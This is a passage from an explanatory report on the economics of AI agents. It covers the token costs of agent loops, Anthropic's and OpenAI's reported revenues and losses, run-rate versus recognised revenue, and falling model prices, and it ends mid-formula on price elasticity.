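# Commercial returns to AI agents and investment in frontier training

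## Background: AI agents, training costs and three kinds of return

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a user and works towards it over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's own software. It runs on a large language model, the same kind of model used in chatbots. Two of the best-known agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, date from 2025, and both began as tools for writing software.

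Most companies that sell agents also build the underlying models, which takes billions of dollars' worth of computing capacity (compute) a year. The money may come from what customers spend on agents now, or from investors, based on what they expect customers to spend later. A developer may also consider a new model worth its cost because it speeds up the developer's own research. These three kinds of return are easy to confuse, partly because the same agent doing the same task can generate all of them.

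### One task, many model calls

A chatbot usually handles a question with one call to the model, which takes in the user's text and returns an answer. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and sellers charge separate rates for input and output tokens.

An agent runs a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) illustrates this with the small job of adding an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project. Codex first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools (one runs commands on the user's machine), rules about which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model first responds with a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the file's text to everything it sent before, and sends it all back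 to the model. The loop continues until the model produces a message for the user, such as "I added a diagram", which can take hundreds of tool calls. If the user replies that something is missing, Codex sends the entire history again with that reply at the end.

The resending is what makes delegation expensive. If the first prompt has *p* tokens, each round adds *d* more, and the agent makes *N* calls, then the model reads

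*Np* + *dN*(*N* − 1)/2

tokens in total. Take a first prompt of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 new tokens per round and 31 calls (invented numbers, but not outlandish ones). The last prompt is 70,000 tokens long. The model has read 1.24 million tokens to get there, nearly eighteen times the length of the final prompt. Caching softens this a good deal: the provider stores its processing of the earlier text and charges much less to reuse it, though Bolin notes that this works only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Changing the list of tools halfway through a conversation is enough to lose the saving.

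*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by running agents built on eight models through 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single-round code-reasoning problem. Those ratios partly reflect the different tasks, since repairing a program takes more work than discussing one. But most of the gap came from input tokens, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

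In one trace from the study, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 31 rounds to work through a problem in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. It planned in round 1, and by round 10 it was reading a test file and writing a script to reproduce the fault. It wrote a debugging script in round 17, ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, and summarised the fix in round 31. Across all 500 problems, rereading cached text was that model's largest cost in every phase of the work, even though it was billed at a discounted rate.

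Spending more did not reliably improve results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but accuracy levelled off well below the highest cost. In the expensive runs, agents more often went back to view and edit the same files. Customers who pay by the token pay for this repetition and for failed runs, so token sales are a poor guide to how much useful work agents have done.

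### What training consists of

Frontier training means building the most capable new models. It has traditionally centred on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Pre-training took 90–99% of all training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers have since started relying on other methods too. They generate synthetic training data, train reward models to score another model's output, and distil large models by training smaller ones on their output. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Developers can score a coding agent's attempts by running the program's tests.

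Before any of this, researchers run experiments, many of which lead to no product. The cost of frontier training should include those failures, which is one reason the price of the final training run understates the total.

Developers use research compute for experiments and training, and serving compute to answer customers' requests. The same chips can do either job, since both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Reinforcement learning makes the two jobs even more alike, because the model has to generate huge amounts of text during training, as it does for customers. But their requirements still differ, since a large pre-training run needs thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, whereas a company can spread serving over many sites and let it rise and fall with demand.

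Still, companies do move capacity between the two. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia interchangeably, according to *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Sozai's summary of an interview with the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic spent years building the software that assigns work to these chips. A company can also rent capacity to a rival. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, wrote in its share prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity to Anthropic there and at a sister site for $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison, 2026).

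When chips are scarce, an hour of compute used for research costs a developer whatever it could have earned by selling that hour. Anthropic has been willing to accept this cost. Rao, quoted in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, said the company would not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that made customers harder to serve. The company's prospectus supports this. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that most of an $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development and, by one estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

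### Who gains from a task

The seller's return is its profit, which is what customers pay for the agent minus the cost of serving them. The buyer's return is the extra output or the saved cost, minus the bill and the staff time spent on supervision. The third return goes to a developer that uses agents in its own research and gets better models, or the same models sooner and more cheaply.

Suppose a software firm has a bug that would take a programmer four hours to fix, at $100 an hour. An agent fixes it instead, reading the 1.24 million tokens worked out above. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm, gives a list price of $4 per million input tokens for the model Claude Opus 5.5, so the input costs about $5. Assume that output brings the bill to $6, ignoring the caching discount. A programmer then spends half an hour checking the fix, which costs $50. The buyer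 has gained $400 − $50 − $6 = $344. If serving those tokens cost the seller $4, the seller has made $2.

The gap is so wide because the price depends on tokens and on what rival sellers charge, and hardly at all on what the fix is worth. The seller would have charged the same $6 to fix a bug that was costing the firm $40,000. If the agent fails, the buyer loses $56 and is left with the bug, but the seller still makes its $2.

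In practice, the seller's revenue and the customer's benefit can differ in either direction. Sacra cites a report that the consulting firm PwC used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Anthropic's revenue from that work reflects what it charges for the model, regardless of the value of the time saved. Willison (2026) repeats an anecdote that an unnamed consultant told the news site Axios, about a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. If it is true, Anthropic earned a lot of revenue that month, but nobody has reported how much the client benefited.

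An AI company might use an agent for the same $6 task internally, to fix a bug in the code that trains its next model. The company pays the $4 serving cost and, if capacity is short, gives up the $2 it could have made from a customer. It saves the programmer's time. It may also finish an experiment a week earlier, which could be worth far more than $344, or nothing if the experiment was waiting for chips anyway. Because there is no sale, the accounts show only a cost.

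This use of AI systems to design, build and test new ones is called AI research automation. When it produces better AI, which then speeds up research again, it becomes a research feedback loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus as making that loop the core of its business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. This is one commentator's reading of a very long document, but it fits with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. Neither measure is in dollars, and outsiders seldom have a dollar figure for the return. For example, Sacra mentions a press report that Anthropic's 15-person chip team was using Claude for design work, but the report gave no figure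 for the time saved.

### Two ways to count revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company books under accounting rules for a period that has ended. Run-rate revenue scales up revenue from a recent short period to a full year. Companies usually multiply the latest month by twelve, but no accounting standard sets the method, and some calculate it differently. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income.

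Recognised revenue and run-rate differ widely for a company that is growing fast. A company with sales of $10 million in January, $20 million in February and $30 million in March has recognised revenue of $60 million for the quarter and a run-rate of $360 million at the end of March. Both figures are correct, but the run-rate is a projection that comes true only if monthly sales stay at the March level or above.

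This assumption is less reliable for agents than for ordinary subscriptions. Much of the income is consumption-based, meaning that customers pay for what they use, and they can cut their use within days. The half-billion-dollar month in the Axios anecdote would by itself add $6 billion to a run-rate, as Willison pointed out, although the client presumably did not intend to repeat it. Investors still often see the run-rate first, because companies announce it when they raise money.

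### The chain from agents to training

The idea that agents pay for their own successors rests on a chain of causes:

capability → revenue → expectations → funding → training → capability

More capable agents bring in more revenue. Rising revenue leads investors, lenders and managers to expect further growth, so they provide money that the company spends on training a more capable frontier model. Any of these steps can fail. For instance, price competition can pass the benefits of a better model to buyers, or the company can spend new funding on serving compute without raising its training budget. A developer that expects a large return from automating its research also has a reason to train the next model even if agents earn it very little.

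Investment in compute can also raise revenue, because more compute lets a company sell more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet full demand. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in a single quarter on costlier short-term capacity, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term supply. During such a shortage, new chips raise revenue as soon as they start running, even if the model doesn't improve.

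It is therefore hard to interpret compute and revenue rising together. This would happen if revenue were paying for training, but also if new chips were letting sellers fill orders they had been turning away. Which rose first is limited evidence, because companies sign for capacity well ahead of the demand they expect. How a company splits new capacity between research and serving customers is better evidence.

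Company accounts record what sellers earn and spend, but leave out most of what buyers gain. Controlled experiments can isolate an agent's effect on a particular task. Company records, surveys and national statistics cover more of the economy, but make it harder to separate the effects of agents from those of other changes. Evidence from inside AI companies is relevant to the third return, though the companies report much of it themselves. Economic models show what would follow from a given set of assumptions, and financing records show when the money moved and on what terms.

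## Company accounts: what sellers of agents earn

Until October 2026, outsiders knew Anthropic's finances mainly from leaks and from the run-rates in its press releases. The company then applied to list its shares, and US law requires applicants to publish accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus dated October 26, included figures up to the end of June, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that the 2026 figures are unaudited. They are still more reliable than a press release, because investors can sue over material errors in a prospectus.

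### Three quarters at Anthropic

| Anthropic in 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.731bn | $11.555bn | $16.956bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of that expense | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.667bn | $0.974bn | −$0.567bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

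Some of the first-quarter entries are calculated by subtraction from the half-year and nine-month totals that Rijo and Sacra give. The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, which includes research and training but not interest, tax or changes in the value of the company's debts. The adjusted margin also excludes pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity.

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) points out that the company made an operating profit in only one of the last seven quarters, the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion.

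Anthropic gave two main reasons for the third-quarter loss. One was the $5.0 billion of short-term compute mentioned earlier. The company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. The $5.0 billion is the full price of the capacity it bought late, and Anthropic would have paid a good part of that even under cheaper contracts. The other reason was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. With only that charge removed, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

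Adjusted profit rose by $300 million to $2.5 billion, even as the margin shrank. This measure makes the company look more profitable because it appears to exclude about $1.1 billion of share-based pay for the quarter, which uses no cash but leaves existing shareholders owning less of the business. Operating cash flow also improved. Sacra puts it at $6.6 billion for the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

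Price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown in growth. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise growth from 47% to about 52%, still far below the earlier 144%. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker than OpenAI's, customers' worries about data retention with the model Fable, and possibly a seasonal dip. He expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The accounts don't show how much each cause contributed, but if he is right about the first, an agent seller's revenue depends heavily on how its latest model compares with its rivals'.

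### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104.0 billion, more than three times its revenue. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributed $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements, which was unrelated to selling or building models.

The adjustment comes mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into a fixed number of shares. If the company's value then triples, the shares it owes are worth $3 billion. A company that carries the note at its current value must record the extra $2 billion as a loss, even though it has paid out no money. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, so its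 notes became much more valuable. Those notes accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the third quarter, changes in the value of notes and similar instruments accounted for $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion loss.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's notes between 2023 and 2025 and recorded a $12.3 billion gain in its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, mainly on its Anthropic stock.

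The nine-month loss includes an operating loss of $1.3 billion and about $8.5 billion from non-operating items other than the revaluations. Existing shareholders do lose out when notes convert, because they end up with a smaller share of the company. But the operating result is the figure to use for estimating what agents earn, because the net loss mostly reflects how much investors raised their valuation of the company.

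### Who pays

Consumption-based fees brought in $26.3 billion of the nine-month revenue, or 79%, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. The consumption share was almost the same in the first half, at 80%, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Subscriptions were also growing quickly. Subtracting their first-half revenue from the nine-month total gives about $3.7 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined.

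Anthropic counts a customer as large if it generated at least $100,000 of revenue over the previous twelve months. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had more than 11,900 large customers at the end of September, up from 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them generated more than $1 million each, and about 250 generated more than $10 million. Large customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue over the twelve months, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who averaged about $230 each, close to the $240 cost of a year's Claude Pro subscription at $20 a month.

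The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue over the nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average, though none exceeded 10%. Their combined share fell to 21% in the third quarter. Losing one would still hurt, and some big buyers of Claude have reason to leave because Anthropic sells products that compete with theirs. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal.

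Anthropic also depends for nearly half its revenue on the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell rival models too. The company estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It would lose that revenue, around $2 billion, if it enforced those rules.

The most striking customer figure is net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure divides what a group of customers spends now by what the same group spent a year ago. It counts customers who have left as zero and excludes new ones. If ten customers each spent $10 a year ago, two have left and the other eight now spend $112.50 each, the group's spending has risen from $100 to $900 and retention is 900%. Retention of 100% would mean that increased spending by some customers exactly offset cuts and departures by others.

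Total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times the figure for a year earlier. If the 900% is representative of the whole customer base, customers who were already buying in 2025 supplied roughly three quarters of that revenue. This estimate is rough because companies choose which customers and periods to include in the measure. A few very large accounts could also produce the high average while most customers spent about the same as before. A ninefold rise is also much easier from a small starting point, which most of these customers had in the autumn of 2025.

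Retention also measures only past spending, and few of these customers have committed to future spending. Kahn reported that Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to recognise, up from $10.8 billion in June. The September figure equals less than eleven weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

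### What serving customers costs

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of what was sold. Before the filing, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, called it his main open question about Anthropic in an interview for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Kahn reported a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the tokens Anthropic served to customers in the first half of 2026. That is about 15% of its $16.3 billion in revenue, which leaves a gross margin of about 85%. At that average, $6 of sales cost Anthropic about 88 cents to serve, compared with $4 in the earlier invented example.

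This margin is new. The cost of revenue rose 135% in a year, which implies it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. Serving customers therefore took nearly 90 cents of each dollar of revenue. Sacra lists several things that lower serving costs, including more efficient models, cached inputs and less idle time for chips, but nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

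The 85% margin discussed in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* refutes one popular claim, that AI companies sell every token at a loss. At least at Anthropic, an extra dollar of sales costs, on average, far less than a dollar to serve.

But the $2.4 billion cost of revenue was only a seventh of the company's operating expenses for the half-year, which totaled about $17.0 billion. The rest included the experiments and training runs behind the models, staff, and sales and administration. A manager deciding whether to accept one more order can ignore the cost of training, because the model already exists. Over a year or two, though, training has to be counted, because customers move their work between Anthropic and OpenAI as each releases a better model. A seller that stopped training would keep its 85% margin but lose business.

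Anthropic's own measure of "compute efficiency" divides revenue by all compute and infrastructure spending, including research on models that haven't earned anything yet. According to Tully, the ratio rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, when Anthropic had about $7.1 billion of revenue left after paying for all its compute. That was not quite enough to cover staff and other expenses, including the donation charge.

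### Do run-rates exaggerate?

People are suspicious of run-rates because companies choose when to publish them. Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* described how companies and their bankers usually release impressive figures ahead of a listing to set price expectations before investors can see audited detail. Any gap between run-rate and recognised revenue usually becomes public once the company files accounts.

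The run-rate figures that Anthropic and the press gave can be checked against the revenue in the company's filing. Multiplying a quarter's recognised revenue by four gives the average run-rate for that quarter, which should be near the figures given at the time.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Times four | Run-rates from around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4bn | $5.5bn | $4bn (July) |
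| Q4 2025 | $2.0bn | $8.2bn | $9bn (end of December) |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7bn | $18.9bn | $30bn (early April) |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | $46.2bn | $47bn (early May) |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | $67.8bn | $65bn (July), $80bn (end of October) |

The July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and the December and April figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic (2026) announced the May figure with a funding round, and the last two figures are from Sacra.

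The two sets of figures fit together well. The only big gap is in the first quarter, where fast growth would produce one because the $30 billion describes the days just after the quarter ended, whereas the $18.9 billion is an average over all three months. The May figure falls near the middle of its quarter and almost matches that quarter's average. For the third quarter, a straight line from $65 billion at the end of July to $80 billion at the end of October gives about $67.5 billion in mid-August, close to the $67.8 billion in the accounts. Invented or badly inflated figures would be unlikely to match this closely.

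The $80 billion figure is less reliable than the others because it is Sacra's estimate and the accounts don't yet cover October. Rijo noted that Anthropic left its October run-rate blank in the amended filing. If the estimate is right and sales hold at that level, the company will take in $20 billion a quarter, 18% more than in the third quarter.

Anthropic's earlier run-rates underestimated its later revenue. Its run-rate was $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, and it booked more than that in the first half of 2026. In the six months after it announced a run-rate of $30 billion, it booked $28.5 billion. Its guidance to investors was also cautious. The Next Web reported that the company expected its run-rate to exceed $50 billion by the end of July, when the actual figure was about $65 billion.

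A narrower version of the sceptics' objection still holds. These run-rates measured current sales accurately and undershot later sales only because sales kept growing. They would overshoot just as badly if sales fell. Anthropic warned investors, in a passage MarketWatch quoted, that it could not promise its revenue would "continue to grow at all".

### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. The writer Ed Zitron published its audited results for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. As at Anthropic, the difference between the two losses comes largely from revaluing financing instruments. Nearly half of all costs went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with compute and owns part of it. About 9% of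 revenue came from two investors, SoftBank ($867 million) and Microsoft ($303 million).

Journalists obtained figures for 2026 that OpenAI had given its investors. Revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter and by almost 50% to $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Between the two quarters, the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion but fell from 150% to 109% of revenue. Adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts that pay at $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of sales.

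On roughly the same adjusted basis, Anthropic made 15 cents per dollar that quarter. But OpenAI has long relied on consumers more than Anthropic has, and ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a loss at OpenAI isn't necessarily a loss on agents.

Revenue isn't quite comparable either. Anthropic counts the full amount of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud marketplace and the marketplace keeps $20 (an invented rate). The first method gives revenue of $100 and an expense of $20, while the second gives revenue of $80. Profit is the same, but the first method makes a company look bigger and its profit margin look thinner. If half of Anthropic's sales went through partners that kept 20%, the second method would cut its third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about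 $15.3 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

OpenAI told investors that it ended September at roughly $50 billion of annualised revenue, about 25% more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Growth during the quarter accounts for most of the difference. If sales grew 50% over the quarter at a steady monthly rate, September revenue would have been about $3.8 billion, or $46 billion annualised, and the annualised rate on the last day would have been near $49 billion. So $50 billion is at the high end of what is consistent with the accounts, but not implausible.

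Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, wrote that the $50 billion was down from the $70 billion OpenAI had told investors a month earlier, and that people took this as an admission of weakness. The Next Web's coverage, however, appears to give the $70 billion as a figure for the end of 2026. If that is right, the $70 billion was a forecast and the $50 billion a current figure, so they don't conflict. It is easy to mistake a forecast for a current figure when no accounts are available to check.

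### How much of the revenue comes from agents?

None of these totals covers agents alone, and figures for individual products are scarce. The best known is for Claude Code, which passed a run-rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026. Rolfes called it the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth, and Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* credited the company's rapid growth in 2026 largely to it. But Claude Code's February run-rate was only about 13% of Anthropic's annualized first-quarter revenue. If that share and the claims about growth are both right, either Claude Code grew much faster than the rest of the company after February, or its sales understate the role of agents.

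The second is very likely true whatever happened to the first. Many customers buy plain access to Claude and build their own agents on top of it. Anthropic records the number of input and output tokens in each model call, and a call from an agent looks much like any other. Anthropic does charge a fee that applies only to agents, $0.08 an hour for running a session on its Managed Agents service, but this is tiny next to the token charges, and many developers don't use the service.

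The 79% of revenue from consumption also cannot be used as a measure of revenue from agents. It includes ordinary uses of a model, such as summarising documents or answering customers' questions, and excludes agents that people run through subscriptions, including Claude Code. Agents and chatbots are also becoming less distinct as products. In September 2026 Anthropic began to merge Cowork, its agent for office work, with its chatbot, so that subscribers no longer have to choose a separate agent interface. OpenAI is bringing Codex and ChatGPT closer together in a similar way.

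Token counts allow an indirect estimate of agents' share of revenue. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. If one task in a hundred went to an agent and the other 99 were chats, the agent would use 1,200 units of tokens and the chats 99, so agents would account for 92% of the total. Caching lowers the price of many of an agent's tokens, but if it cut the average price of all of them by 90%, agents would still bring in 55% of the revenue. The one-in-a-hundred share is a guess and the ratio comes from programming, so this shows only that agents can dominate usage-based revenue while handling a small minority of requests.

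Anthropic's customer data support the same conclusion. A company would struggle to spend $2.2 million a year on staff typing questions into a chatbot, and existing customers would find it even harder to increase their spending ninefold in a year that way. Sacra notes that spending on agents can grow with the number and length of delegated tasks even if the number of users stays the same. Automated document processing could produce a similar pattern, so this isn't proof. Still, agents seem likely to account for more than half of Anthropic's consumption revenue, and very unlikely to account for as little as Claude Code's 13%.

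OpenAI's revenue from agents is more uncertain. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credited the rebound to newer models and products for businesses, and Dina cites a Bloomberg report that also credits price cuts and a push into agents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that business customers had come to supply more than half of revenue. That share sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for agent sales, because it includes companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff and leaves out individuals who pay for Codex.

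Google and Microsoft are harder still to assess, because they sell agents as part of much larger cloud and software businesses. When a company pays for an office suite that includes an agent, any division of the price between the suite and the agent is arbitrary.

Adding up the revenue of every seller would overstate the market, because some of the money would be counted twice. Coding tools such as Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot offer models from several developers and pay those developers for access. If a programmer pays a coding tool $20 and the tool's maker spends $12 of it on Claude (again invented figures), the maker reports $20 of revenue and Anthropic reports $12, although the programmer has spent only $20 on agents. The amount of double counting changes when a toolmaker switches suppliers or builds its own model, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5, which it based on an open-weight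 model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

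## Prices and usage: whether spending holds up as agents get cheaper

Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much in the autumn of 2026 as they had a year earlier. Over the same year, the price of a given level of AI performance fell steeply. If prices keep falling this way, spending can keep growing only if customers give agents much more work each year, or harder work, and keep buying from the same sellers.

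### How customers pay

Individuals mostly buy a monthly subscription with a usage cap. Developers and large companies usually pay per token. A few services, such as Anthropic's Managed Agents, also charge for time. Sellers can also charge per result, such as a fixed fee for each bug an agent fixes.

When a job takes three times as many tokens as usual, the seller pays for the extra tokens under a per-result fee, or under a subscription until the customer reaches the cap, while the customer pays for them under metered pricing. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Morningstar that pricing would probably move towards charging per completed task, but in late 2025 and early 2026 the two biggest sellers of agents moved business customers onto metered pricing.

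Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, reported paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each. In 30 days of what he called moderately heavy use, he went through $1,199.79 worth of tokens in Claude Code and $980.37 worth in Codex, or about $2,180 of tokens for $200.

List prices are far above the cost of serving, so the sellers didn't lose $1,980 on him. Anthropic's serving costs average about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and at that rate his Claude Code use would have cost around $180 to serve. The actual cost was probably lower, because discounted subscriptions raise that average. He may still have cost Anthropic more than the $100 he paid, with lighter users making up the difference.

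Anthropic used to sell Enterprise seats that included a typical workday's usage. It now charges $20 per seat a month, plus list price for every token. Willison had assumed that big companies were getting discounts like his, but under the new terms an employee who used Claude Code as much as he did would cost about $1,220 a month. A spokesperson dated the change to November 2025, but many customers learnt of it only when they renewed their contracts. OpenAI switched Codex to token-based prices on April 2, 2026, and extended them to existing Enterprise customers on April 23.

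Large customers also commit to an amount in advance, which lets Anthropic sign big contracts without first securing enough chips for unlimited use, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the corporate spending platform Ramp, argued that metering creates a conflict of interest because it rewards Anthropic for steering customers towards expensive models when cheaper ones would do.

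### How fast prices are falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarised a study by the research group Epoch AI of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The researchers calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each benchmark at different dates over the past three years. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

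On average, the price of a given score fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The yearly fall was 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. Prices fell faster for newer performance levels, at a 75-fold yearly rate just after a model first reached a score and a 4.7-fold rate two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. If so, the premium shrinks quickly, because a 75-fold yearly rate cuts the price by two thirds in the first three months.

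In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asked whether investors were partly subsidizing the lower prices by covering AI companies' losses. Anthropic's accounts suggest they were not, at least for the cost of serving customers, because its gross margin rose sharply while prices fell.

If customers paid a thirteenth of last year's price and spent nine times as much, they would have bought 9 × 13 = 117 times as much. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that agentic inference capacity, roughly the amount of agent work that the available chips can do, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Anthropic may have won a larger share of those chips and got more out of each one with more efficient models, but together these gains would have to account for a large difference, about 25-fold.

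Customers probably never paid a thirteenth of the old price for agents. The 13-fold fall applies to someone who wants answers of last year's quality and always switches to the cheapest model that can give them. Buyers of agents tend to want the newest model, which can cost more than the one it replaces. Willison noted that GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 at twice the price of GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 because its new tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) produced more tokens from the same text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell.

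Customers also give newer agents longer tasks. In a hypothetical case, a company's bill would rise ninefold if it ran four times as many tasks, each task used three times as many tokens, and the average token cost 25% less (4 × 3 × 0.75 = 9). These numbers seem more plausible than the figure of 117.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares several ways of measuring the fall in model prices, using about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. One follows the price of each model over time, as statistical agencies do for software. Another records a price cut when a better model is released at the same price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* instead tracks the average price American businesses pay per token, which also falls when they switch to cheaper models.

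| Source | Price measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | −92% a year |
| Zhu | Posted token price, adjusted for quality | −52% a year |
| Zhu | Posted token price of the same model | −10% a year |
| Zhu | Buyer's price per completed task | No longer falling |
| Ramp | Average price paid per token | −41% from March to September 2026 |

The per-task price stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, increased token use faster than tokens got cheaper. The quality-adjusted figure depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. When Zhu left out benchmarks suspected of contamination (their questions may have leaked into training data), the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimate moved by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with the 52% fall, equal to 0.73 log points.

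For a seller's revenue, the per-task price matters more than the price of a fixed score, and it has been much steadier.

### How much usage has to grow

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If elasticity is a constant *ε*, the quantity sold is proportional to *P*^(−*ε*), where *P* is the price, and revenue is proportional to

*P* × *P*^(−*ε*) = *P*^(1−*ε*)

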